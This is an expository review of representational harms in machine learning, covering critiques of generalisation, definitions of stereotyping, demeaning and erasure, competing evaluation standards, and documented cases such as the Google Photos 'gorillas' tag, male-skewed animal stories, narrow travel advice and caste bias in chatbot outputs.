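# Representational harms from machine learning that prizes generalisation: recognising, tracing and reducing them

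## What representational harm is and why generalisation is blamed for it

A machine-learning system does representational harm when it stereotypes a group of people, demeans them, or leaves them out. For example, in Anthropology News, the ethnologist Anders Kristian Munk (2023) described asking the image generator Stable Diffusion for a "wedding ceremony for my daughter" and similar scenes. It showed the couple on a lawn among trees, the bride in a white gown and the groom in a suit or black tie. It could also produce Hindu, Jewish and Muslim weddings, with different clothes and settings, but only if he asked for them by name.

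Other image models behave similarly. Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, gave five openly available models prompts such as "bride and groom". Each prompt named one of six countries or no country. The pictures from prompts without a country were most similar to the American ones, scoring 0.892 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of visual types. By comparison, the Chinese and Korean pictures scored 0.888 against each other. A smaller study, *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025), found that the model Flux-1 tended to show Western settings and white couples for "people getting married". The default also appears outside weddings. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) pointed out that "a house of worship" produced American-looking churches.

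The complaint in these examples is about social standing rather than lost money or jobs. One community's weddings are treated as the default, while everyone else's are described with an adjective. Some critics trace this to generalisation, a model's ability to do well on cases outside its training data, which the whole field of machine learning prizes. That is surprising, because a model that cannot generalise is useless.

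### Harm by allocation and harm by portrayal

The terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm" date from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper called "The Problem With Bias" at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. Crawford presented the distinction to a larger audience that December in a keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo's report on the talk, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, an allocative harm arises when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms arise when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource.

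Research on fairness had until then concentrated on allocation, which suits software that screens loan or job applicants but suits image and language systems less well. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that people seldom use such systems to hand out opportunities. The systems produce pictures and sentences, which can change what people believe about a group and so the group's place in society. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) adopted the same distinction between allocative and representational harm to describe how harm enters a machine-learning project.

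One case can involve both kinds of harm. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may turn the applicant down because of it. Crawford argued that the association with crime does harm outside hiring too. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford went further in the keynote and traced all allocative harm to representational harm. That seems too strong, because a lender can refuse a sound applicant over a missing record, which involves no portrayal of anyone.

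*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists five kinds of representational harm from Crawford's framework: stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, failures of recognition, and ex-nomination, which means treating a dominant group as so normal that it needs no name. The unprompted white gown fits ex-nomination best. The boundaries are still disputed, and *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) argues that loose definitions have led to invalid measurements and ineffective fixes.

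### What training makes small

To see why anyone would connect this with generalisation, it helps to know what a model's training does. Take *n* training examples, each with an input *x* and a desired output *y*. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty for the distance between the model's output *f(x)* and *y*. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average penalty small. Statisticians call that average the empirical risk:

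$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Developers then compute the same kind of average on test data, which they kept out of training. If the error stays low, they say that the model generalises. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) puts accurate prediction on new data at the core of the statistical idea of generalisation. It gives the classical assumption that new data resemble the training data because both are drawn independently from one distribution. When the test data differ from the training data, no mathematical guarantee holds in general.

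The formula gives every example the same weight, 1/*n*, regardless of where it comes from or whom it concerns. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test photographs of weddings show white gowns. A classifier that recognises all 950 as weddings, but none of the other 50, scores 95 per cent.

Generative models are trained the same way but have different outputs. For a language model, *y* is the next fragment of text, and the loss is large when the model gave that fragment a low probability. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, first on sample answers and then on judgements about which of several answers people prefer. Post-training still involves averaging, but over prompts and human ratings instead of pages of text.

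A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. In diffusion, the common design, the developer adds random noise to a training picture and the model learns to predict that noise, again by minimising the average error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's words. Commercial products often use a language model to rewrite the request first, which is called prompt revision. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) records Google's Imagen 4 expanding "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset before it drew anything. A narrow picture can therefore result from the captions, the averaging, the human ratings or the rewriting, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

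### The argument against prizing generalisation

The best-known case against generalisation comes from a study of what machine-learning researchers say they value. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined the 100 most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and noted every property that each sentence presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

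Performance was the most common value, upheld in 96 per cent of the papers, followed by generalisation in 89 per cent. Building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty came next. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and 98 did not mention any possible negative effect of the work. Two annotators independently read 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a given paper upheld (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect) but substantially on how the values rank across the whole set, so the ranking is the more reliable result.

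One of the three criticisms that Birhane and colleagues make about generalisation concerns the evidence for it. A paper typically shows that its model generalises by reporting good scores on several data sets or tasks, but its authors rarely justify the choice of tasks or discuss whether the results would carry over beyond them. "It generalises" then means that the model did well on the benchmarks the authors picked. Averaging makes this worse. The papers consistently measure performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions with equal weights, which Birhane and colleagues call a value-laden choice because it may give low priority to people who are rare in the data.

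The criticism most relevant to the wedding is about representation. Institutions that prize generalisation gather data sets from many domains and then treat those as the only ones that matter. They reduce every situation, from the top down, to a common set of representations. They could instead treat a setting as distinct and allow that it might need a quite different technology, or none. The study argues that, in practice, people working on generalisation often aim for a single model for everybody and disparage users' differing needs. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the study, places this in a longer history of reducing messy, context-bound human behaviour to an "essence" or a single representation.

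The remaining criticism is that believing generalisation is possible means assuming that future cases will resemble past ones, or that it is right to treat them as if they did. Past data contain stereotypes and injustices, so a model that extends past patterns extends them too. Predictions can also help bring about what they predict once people act on them. If every picture library fills with white-gown weddings, the next data set will contain more of them. (This example is not from the study, which makes the point in general terms.) None of the 100 papers acknowledged this effect or tried to counteract it.

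### Two senses of generalisation

Generalisation has two meanings here. In the narrow, statistical sense, a model generalises if its error stays low on unseen data of the kind it trained on. In the broad sense, it generalises if it serves many tasks, places and kinds of people. Ilievski and colleagues similarly distinguish abstracting a pattern from examples from extending that pattern to other situations, and they note that the mathematical theory mostly covers abstraction.

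A model can generalise well in the narrow sense without being general-purpose, and a general-purpose model can generalise poorly. A small model trained on wedding photographs from Lagos might generalise very well to other wedding photographs from Lagos, but that would be no reason to expect it to describe weddings in Lahore or Ohio. A general-purpose image model is used in all three places, yet its error may be low in only one of them.

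Birhane and colleagues count both a small gap between training and test results and flexibility across tasks as generalisation. Their example sentences include both kinds. One reports better results on held-out documents, and another describes a "rather general" network and lists the language tasks it can do. So we can't tell from the 89 per cent figure how many papers had the goal of building one model for everything.

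The criticisms also apply to different senses of generalisation. The complaint about common representations applies to the broad sense, but not to the Lagos model. The complaint that new data may not resemble old applies to both senses, since the narrow one assumes that it will. The complaint about unjustified tasks concerns the move from the narrow sense to the broad one, where authors show low error on a handful of benchmarks and claim wide usefulness.

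Some representational harms come from too little generalisation. One example in Crawford's 2017 keynote was software that wrongly classifies smiling East Asian people as blinking. The software plausibly learned what open eyes look like from other faces and failed on these. Better generalisation, in the narrow sense and with East Asian faces in the test data, would fix the problem. Anyone who blames generalisation for the wedding example therefore has to explain why it causes harm there but would reduce it here. The likeliest explanation is that a face detector has a right answer for every face, whereas "a wedding" has many good answers and the request does not specify which is wanted.

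Using one model for everything does not mean everyone has to get the same picture, either. The version of Stable Diffusion that Munk used could produce a Hindu ceremony on request. He also browsed LAION-5B, the large public collection of captioned images from which the model's training set came. The weddings he found there were more varied in dress and setting than the ones the model produced, and Hindu dress was dominant in the results for "a marriage ceremony". He did not count the images, and the model had trained only on the part of the collection with English captions. Even so, his observation counts against the idea that the model simply lacks a representation of other people's weddings.

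### How far the study supports the claim

Birhane and colleagues studied papers, not deployed systems or their outputs, so they show only that influential researchers praise generalisation and seldom discuss its drawbacks. They deliberately chose the most cited papers because those shape the field, and they leave it to later work to test whether the pattern holds for other years and conferences. The newest papers in their sample date from 2019, before general-purpose chatbots and image generators reached the public. Those products arguably fit the description "one model for everything" better than most of the sampled papers do.

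They rely on others for the step from generalisation to harm, citing Crawford's keynote and a mathematical paper for the claim that applying a single representational framework to everything leads to representational harms. The keynote, at least as Gizmodo reported it, gives a reason to worry about who sets the framework. Crawford asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work" when engineers correct a biased result. Her argument is about power over representation, and the report contains no test of what generalisation does.

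The mathematical paper is by Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*. They model stereotyping as a distortion of the data. Each person in a group is a point *p* in a space of features, and one member, *c*, serves as the stereotypical example. Stereotyping drags everyone in the group towards that member:

$$p_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha c$$

At α = 0 nothing moves, and at α = 1 every member of the group becomes identical to the example. Points outside the group stay where they are. Abbasi and colleagues work out how the distortion changes the results of standard methods such as linear regression, and test a way of reversing it on synthetic data.

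This formal model describes flattening, the reduction of a varied group to a few features, and shows how a distorted portrayal can feed into unequal decisions. But the distortion happens before training starts. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that it arises when people collect data (police officers who expect crime from one group will record more of it there) or when they leave out features that tell members of a group apart. The formal model doesn't depend on how broadly anyone intends to apply the result. If anything, it supports blaming data and measurement for the harm. Testing the claim about generalisation itself would require training one model for the overall average and others for particular groups or places, all on the same data, and checking whether the shared model portrays people worse.

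## Deciding whether an output is a representational harm

Finding out whether one model portrays people worse than another requires deciding which outputs count as harmful. This is difficult partly because "harm" can mean either the output or its consequences. If a chatbot calls an ethnic group lazy, anyone can check the sentence on the screen, but it is much harder to find out whether a reader then thinks less of the group.

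*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* separates what an output does from the harm that results, using an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by saying things. The question "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose, which is to make a request, and effects, which may or may not include someone passing the salt. A chatbot's output also has a wording, a purpose and effects. The paper denies that such systems have intentions, so it treats the purpose as whatever readers reasonably take it to be. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things an output does, while representational harm is the effect of further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, meaning an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

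This separation isn't entirely clean. The paper holds that an output cements the hierarchy as soon as it appears, because it reproduces that hierarchy. Changes in what readers believe or feel may come then or later. By this definition, an assessor who finds a stereotyping output has found a harm, without having to study readers. This makes testing easier, but counting such outputs doesn't measure how much they affected anyone.

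### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

The paper's example sentences come from ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-generated text that developers use to train detectors of implicit toxicity.

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people in some characteristic, and treats that characteristic as a sign of truly belonging. The example is "Gay men are not very masculine." A masculine gay man then looks like an exception, or somehow less of a gay man.
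- **Demeaning** lowers a group by marking it as different, without making the characteristic a test of membership. The example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
- **Erasure** makes a hierarchy look simpler than it is, by denying or blurring a distinction that matters socially. The example is "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

Stereotyping and demeaning can be hard to tell apart, and one output can do both. The paper discusses a sentence whose speaker looks at women the way he looks at Ferraris, admiring them but knowing he will never get one. The sentence stereotypes women as unobtainable and demeans them by comparing them to objects. Annotators for FairPrism, a data set of 5,000 prompts and AI responses, had judged the same sentence to be neither stereotyping nor demeaning. In practice, whether any of the three definitions applies probably matters more than which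 one does.

A stereotype can attribute a good characteristic to a group. "Asian students are naturally good at maths" treats the students as alike and different from others, and it implies that a student who struggles with maths also falls short as an Asian student. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, cite research in which members of such "model minorities" experienced more stress and lower self-esteem. The speech-act paper also classifies praise such as "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as demeaning, because it reduces people to one admirable trait.

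To do representational harm, an output must not only mention a hierarchy of social groups but also present it as right, offer a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or alter it, for instance by denying that one of the groups exists. The sentence "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" mentions a hierarchy of sexual orientations without supporting it. A rule that flagged every mention of a group would flag this sentence as well as insults.

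Sentences about individuals are harder to classify. "Women are terrible at math" is plainly a stereotype, but "Sally is terrible at math" is less clear. The FairPrism guidelines count the second sentence as somewhat stereotyping. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* does not, because the sentence doesn't establish that Sally is a woman (or even human) and may be a fair report of her marks. That seems right for a single sentence, but judging each sentence this way would miss the pattern if a chatbot wrote a thousand school stories in which the Sallys failed maths and the Toms passed.

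The paper acknowledges this limit. Its definitions cover individual outputs rather than distributions of outputs, and language rather than pictures. Both gaps matter for the wedding pictures that Munk got from Stable Diffusion. The problem is that the model produces the same kind of picture nearly every time. A single picture of a white gown would not imply anything about weddings in general.

### What to specify before calling something erasure

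Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish, because the assessor often has to show that something is missing. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that anyone alleging erasure should specify. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The paper's main example is a program that summarises news articles. Given a report of a police shooting, the program produces a summary that includes the sentence "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

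| What to specify | Meaning | In the news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output may have erased | The police officers' role in the death |
| Object of analysis | Where the assessor looks for the erasure | The summary |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the output ought not to repeat | News media playing down the police's use of deadly force |
| Base knowledge | The information that the output should reflect | The contents of the article |
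| Alternative | An output that repeats the pattern less | "Police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output gives the target less weight than the alternative does | "Died" needs no killer, and "officer-involved" leaves it unclear who fired |

Erasure means that the target is emphasised less in the object of analysis than in an alternative that fits the same base knowledge and repeats the background conditions less. The assessor can start anywhere in the table. For example, someone who already knows how newspapers write about police killings might start with the background conditions and look for summaries that repeat them.

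The target need not be the group that is harmed. In the example, the target is what the officers did, but the people who could be harmed most are presumably those whom the police might shoot. Liu and colleagues make the same point about histories that leave out the colonising states, an omission that harms Indigenous communities rather than the states.

The test also rules out some cases. Suppose neither an article nor its summary gives the nationalities of the people in the story. Accusing the summariser of erasing national identities would be unreasonable, because a summary should contain only what its source contains. The accusation fails on base knowledge, and any fault is in the article.

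A second case fails for a different reason. An article described thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob foreign tourists. It mentioned a Chilean victim and two Chinese victims, and said that the suspects looked southern European. The summary clearly omitted these details. But Liu and colleagues could not identify an unjust pattern, between Scots and tourists or between Scots and southern Europeans, that the omission would repeat, so they decline to call it erasure. They are also unsure that including the nationalities would improve the summary. It might well make it worse, since describing the thieves as southern European could feed a stereotype.

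Erasure can also come from adding something false. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an article reported that a white man told another customer that a bar was "not for blacks" and then hit him with a bottle. The summariser described the victim as white, which removed the racial motive from an alleged hate crime. They argue that this repeats the under-reporting and misreporting of racist attacks in the American media.

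Summaries are the easy case, because the output should reflect the source document. A general-purpose chatbot or image generator has no such document. Users may expect a question-answering system to know about traditions described only in other languages, even if its developers trained it only on English. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the authors rarely specified what a better output would be. One of the papers measured how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. There is no obvious reason for those two numbers to match, since the model's users may come from a quite different mix of countries.

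The wedding pictures have this problem. The object of analysis would have to be a batch of pictures, and the base knowledge would plausibly be weddings around the world. The background condition is the habit of treating Western customs as normal, and the de-emphasis is that other weddings appear only on request. The alternative is much less obvious. It could be a batch that matches the mix of weddings worldwide, a batch that fits the user's country, or a question asking which kind of wedding the user means. An assessor who can't choose among these can still say that something is wrong with the pictures, but not yet what the system should have done.

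### One tag, several harms

Some of these categories come from work on older software that attaches descriptive tags to photographs. In 2023, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* listed four harms that such software can do: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying social groups. Reifying a group means treating it as natural and fixed, although people dispute and redraw its boundaries.

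Software that tags a photograph "woman" can cause all four harms. It reifies gender by treating it as something a camera can see. It stereotypes if long hair makes the tag more likely. It demeans people when it gets their gender wrong, or when it reliably recognises white women as women but fails with Black women. It erases non-binary people if its list of tags has no entry for them. The later speech-act paper instead treats reifying as a consequence of the other three, which changes how the harms relate but doesn't make the tag any less harmful.

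Reducing one harm can cause another. To avoid reifying social groups, a developer could delete every tag that names one. A photograph of suffragists marching might then be tagged "people", "walking" and "street", which erases what the march was about. Deleting tags for religious objects and dress would prevent some demeaning mistakes, but the groups that use them would disappear from the descriptions. Forcing the tags for Black and white football players into the same proportions would remove a stereotyped difference, but it may also hide how race affects the players' lives.

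The 2023 paper suggests that the intended use can at least partly determine which harms matter most, and it does not rank them in general. A social media company might drop risky tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning anyone. A developer whose software describes pictures to blind people might accept some wrong tags because they think leaving people out is worse.

Intended use won't settle every conflict. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that some social impacts can't be traded off on a common scale. Their example is a language model that serves speakers of Indigenous languages badly. Collecting more text in those languages would improve the model, and an assessor who considered only the erasure would recommend it. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data, and passing it on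 to their own children, than about wider access to the technology. Berman and colleagues conclude that developers are badly placed to make this choice and that the communities should lead it.

### Facts, equal standing or changed minds

All these definitions require someone to judge which hierarchies are harmful and which alternative is better. Researchers often avoid that judgement by comparing outputs with facts or survey data. Engelmann and Susser (2026) describe the usual method in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. Researchers collect the opinions of a group's members, or take them from an existing source such as the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. They then train a model to reproduce those opinions more faithfully and measure how closely its outputs match.

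This approach is attractive because developers can measure a mismatch, track it and reduce it, and because many harmful portrayals really are false. For example, the summary that changed the victim's race contradicted the article's plain wording.

Engelmann and Susser treat inaccuracy as a warning sign of representational harm, but they reject accuracy as the standard for judging it. They argue that a social group has no stable set of members, beliefs and customs against which to check a portrayal. People migrate, belong to several groups at once and argue about what their own culture is. Any data set presented as a description of the group therefore reflects one side of those arguments. More varied annotators may not help, because the usual training method averages their ratings into one target, which removes the disagreement.

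It is also unclear who has the authority to decide whether a portrayal is accurate. Developers can consult the group portrayed, but they usually still choose whom to consult, what to ask and whether the answers change anything.

Their remaining objection is that an accurate portrayal can keep people subordinate. They cite Safiya Noble's 2013 analysis of commercial image search, in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. These results roughly matched the American workforce of the time, but arguably also strengthened the association of women with the lower-status, lower-paid job.

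Engelmann and Susser propose replacing accuracy as the standard with "parity of participation", an idea from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. Fraser holds that a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. This requires enough material resources for everyone and institutions whose norms don't systematically devalue some categories of people. Norms can devalue a group by attributing too much difference to it or by ignoring what is distinctive about it, a contrast close to that between stereotyping and erasure. Applying this standard to an AI output means asking whether the output helps keep some people from taking part in society as equals.

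Fraser applies the standard both between groups and within them. A marriage law that excludes same-sex couples fails between groups because it marks those couples as deficient. Within groups, a religious minority can't demand recognition for a practice that subordinates its own women. Under this standard, the approval of a group or its leaders doesn't settle whether a portrayal is acceptable, which is an advantage over simply asking members what they think of a picture.

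Parity's weakness is that it gives no procedure for reaching a verdict. Fraser says that no algorithm can calculate it, and Engelmann and Susser leave the answer to public debate. Someone still has to convene that debate and decide what follows from it, so the problem of authority returns. The objection about referents partly returns too, because an assessor can't say that an output lowers a group's standing without some idea of who is in the group. That objection has little force, though, against facts that people can count, such as the share of American doctors who are women. The dispute there is over whether the pictures should match the number.

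Chien and Danks surveyed existing definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all refer to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They instead define the harm as a change in what people believe, feel or consider possible that may leave someone worse off, and treat the behaviour as only evidence of it.

Chien and Danks illustrate this with a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars. The answer lists only men, beginning with Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. It contains no insult, but a girl who plays soccer may conclude that she has little chance of recognition or a paid career, and may stop considering a career in the sport. Chien and Danks suggest looking for such changes with existing psychological questionnaires, such as a four-item scale of how competent people feel, which users would answer before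 and after the conversation.

They did not test any users, so the example only shows what to look for. They also admit that the effects would be difficult to measure. Some might take years to appear, and tracing them to one conversation would be even harder. Constant questionnaires would annoy users and distort the answers. If harm is a change in someone's mind, the same list of players can harm one reader and not another, so reviewers cannot determine whether the list is harmful just by reading it.

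### The same pictures under each standard

Noble's example works as a test if we add invented numbers. Suppose an image generator draws 100 doctors, 70 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and that these proportions exactly match those in each profession in the user's country.

The pictures pass the standard of accuracy, but the same pictures would fail it for a user in a country where most doctors are women. Comparing the pictures with the real proportion of male doctors is still worthwhile, because it would have revealed the problem if the generator had drawn 95 male doctors.

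The speech-act definitions don't clearly apply here, because they cover statements and no single picture is a statement about doctors. If an assessor reads the whole batch as the statement "doctors are men", the batch is stereotyping, but 30 of the doctors are women, which is evidence against that reading.

Under Fraser's standard, the pictures can be harmful even though they match the workforce. The assessor asks whether they help to keep women in a lower position, for instance by making patients more likely to mistake a female doctor for a nurse. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more women than the workforce contains. They also grant that there are reasonable arguments against doing so, and that departing from the facts may make a system somewhat less reliable and less trusted. They would leave the decision to collective debate.

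Chien and Danks would have a researcher show the pictures to people and find out whether, say, fewer girls then think of becoming doctors before calling the pictures a harm. Even a well-measured effect needs a moral judgement before it counts for or against the output. More balanced pictures might, for example, encourage girls and slightly discourage boys, and someone would have to decide whether the boys had been harmed. Chien and Danks discuss the parallel case of a model that shows only men when someone asks for a computer scientist, and argue that men have no claim to an advantage that comes from a biased history. They measure harm against a moral baseline, in which anyone with the skills can be a computer scientist, rather than against the present state of affairs.

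It seems best to use the standards for different purposes. Comparing an output with the facts takes little effort and catches gross distortions, but it can't show that the output is harmless, because an accurate portrayal may still subordinate people. Parity of participation gives a reason to object to such a portrayal. A claim that the portrayal has changed what people think needs evidence from people.

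### Questions for the assessor

The answers also depend on the setting. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that the community or sector that uses a general list of harms has to rework it first. They take schools as their example, where pupils need room to make mistakes and teachers hold an authority that they lack elsewhere. A stereotype in an AI tutor's answer may carry some of that authority. With the setting in view, an assessor has these questions to answer:

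1. Is the complaint about one output, a pattern across many outputs, or an effect on the people who see them?
2. Which group does the output concern, and which hierarchy? Does the output support the hierarchy or only mention it?
3. Does it make the group's members look alike and different from everyone else, does it lower them, or does it blur a distinction that matters? More than one answer may be yes, and praise doesn't rule any of them out.
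4. What should the output have reflected: a source document, a country's statistics, the accounts of the group's own members? If the missing fact was never in that source, the output didn't erase it.
5. What would a better output look like, and which unjust pattern would it avoid repeating?
6. Would that better output harm anyone else, or do a different harm to the same people?
7. If the claim is that the output changed someone's beliefs, feelings or plans, who has checked, and with whom?
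8. Who is giving these answers, and what can the people whom the output portrays do if they disagree?

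## Documented cases in deployed systems

Some outputs are so plainly harmful that an assessor hardly needs a list of questions. In 2015 the automatic tagging in Google's new Photos app labelled a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, and his friend as "gorillas". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that when Alciné complained on Twitter, a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, replied that this was "100% not OK", and the company apologised. Racists have long compared Black people to apes, so the tag was demeaning even if nobody at Google intended it.

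### The label that Google blocked

Zunger told Alciné that Google was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The lasting change was to the words Google used as tags. According to Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, the company blocked "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

In May 2023, eight years after the complaint, Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The undated Museum of Failure page describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later". Google has since added Ask Photos, a search that uses its Gemini model, but users keep the older search unless they opt in, as Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains. So the block may well still affect many people in 2026, although PetaPixel's report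 is more than three years old.

Blocking the word reliably prevents the insult and causes little inconvenience, except to users who photograph apes. But people outside Google can't see the tags the app suppresses, so they can't tell whether the underlying model still makes the mistake.

The cause is also a guess. Museum of Failure blames biased and incomplete training data, and Zunger's remark about dark-skinned faces suggests the same cause, but neither is a test. A test would involve retraining the model on more varied faces to see whether the error went away, or at least comparing error rates between groups. Single examples can mislead. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes an iPhone that filed pictures of Black people under "Animal", but a white colleague had found her own children under the same label.

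Google Photos had also tagged dogs as horses that spring. An average accuracy score would count that mistake the same as the gorilla tag.

### What the answers leave out

A shortage of female characters shows only across many stories, whereas a single gorilla tag was enough to establish the harm. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington looked for this shortage by asking six language models to continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. They used seven animals and four destinations, varied how random the models' choices were, and repeated each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. A program then picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its results closely matched the researchers' own labels on a sample of 200 stories.

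Only 513 of the stories, or 2.2 per cent, had a female animal, and eight of the 3,400 bears were female. Another 40.6 per cent of the stories had a male animal, and the rest used "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear".

People have a male bias too, but a smaller one. The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet, had earlier given 1,327 volunteers nearly the same task, and 13.4 per cent wrote about a female animal. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers teach models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias. They argue that relying on this neutrality makes the bias worse, because the animals that do get a gender are nearly all male.

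Their figures are good evidence of erasure but weaker evidence for this explanation. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, shows what share of the animals with a gender were female.

| Author of the stories | No gender (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
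| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Human volunteers | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

Something other than neutrality must explain why almost all of GPT-5.1's gendered animals are male, because GPT-5.1 avoids gender less than people do. If neutrality removed female characters in particular, the models that avoid gender most should have the most uneven split between male and female among the characters they do gender. Mistral fits that pattern, but OLMo 3 avoids gender most of all and its split is close to the human one.

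The comparison with people also needs care. Finkley and colleagues report that models were six times less likely than people to produce a female animal, but this figure uses the models' stories from all four settings, while the volunteers wrote only about the river. In the river stories, 2.8 per cent of the models' animals were female, so the gap is closer to five times. The models also produced fewer male animals there than people did (31.6 per cent against 39.8).

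Nobody has shown the cause. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls the neutrality safeguard a hypothesis and says of the models that "we can only poke at them from the outside". The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that post-training plays a part, but OpenAI may also have changed the training text. OLMo 3 would be a good model to study because its developers release it openly, so researchers could compare the base model with the tuned one.

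Models leave out places as well as characters. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Google researchers Qadri, Davani and colleagues tested travel advice from PaLM 2, a Google model that outside developers could build into their own products. They collected 280 answers to questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covering seven interests and four kinds of application, such as a tutor or an information chatbot.

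Almost half the answers named a city in southern Europe. None named a city in western, eastern or central Africa, in Central Asia or in the Caribbean. The choice was narrow even within favoured regions, since every northern European city named was London and 94 per cent of the western European answers were Paris. South Asian cities were suggested often only when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and the usual suggestion was Varanasi.

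As with the wedding pictures, the right mix is unclear, but leaving whole regions out of all 280 answers is hard to defend by any standard.

Qadri and colleagues also studied flattening, which they call simplification. They had the older PaLM model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters in India marked the themes in each one. European and North American cities scored highest for culture, while nine of the ten lowest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than those of cities on any other continent. The researchers link this to Western media's long habit of presenting Africa as a development problem.

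The evidence here is weaker than for the travel advice. Raters found culture in 21.4 per cent of the African descriptions and the economy in 20.0 per cent, so the model did not write about African economies instead of African culture. But one of the five prompts asked about the city's culture, so the 21.4 per cent is roughly what we would expect if the model discussed culture in African cities only when asked.

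The omissions appeared even though the chatbot's instructions already contained safeguards against stereotypes. Qadri and colleagues suspect the cause is the training text, which represents some places much better than others, but they did not test this. Google has since replaced both models, so the percentages are a better guide to 2022 and 2023 than to the present.

### Caste and colonial stereotypes

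An answer can also mention a group and portray it badly. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's products were full of caste bias. Caste is a hereditary hierarchy in India, with Brahmins traditionally at the top and Dalits among its most oppressed members. Singha, a Dalit academic in the report, had used ChatGPT for a cover letter, and it changed his surname to Sharma, which suggests a privileged caste. In an extract published by The Living Library, he makes a criticism close to the complaint about generalisation, saying that ChatGPT "reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter" by going with what is most probable.

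Researchers have also given ChatGPT sentences to complete. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), GPT-5 often finished "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and when asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin". Across thousands of prompts, engineers and professors were given surnames such as Sharma and Iyer, while Dalit-sounding names were given to people who did dirty or dangerous work or who featured in inspiring stories about overcoming it.

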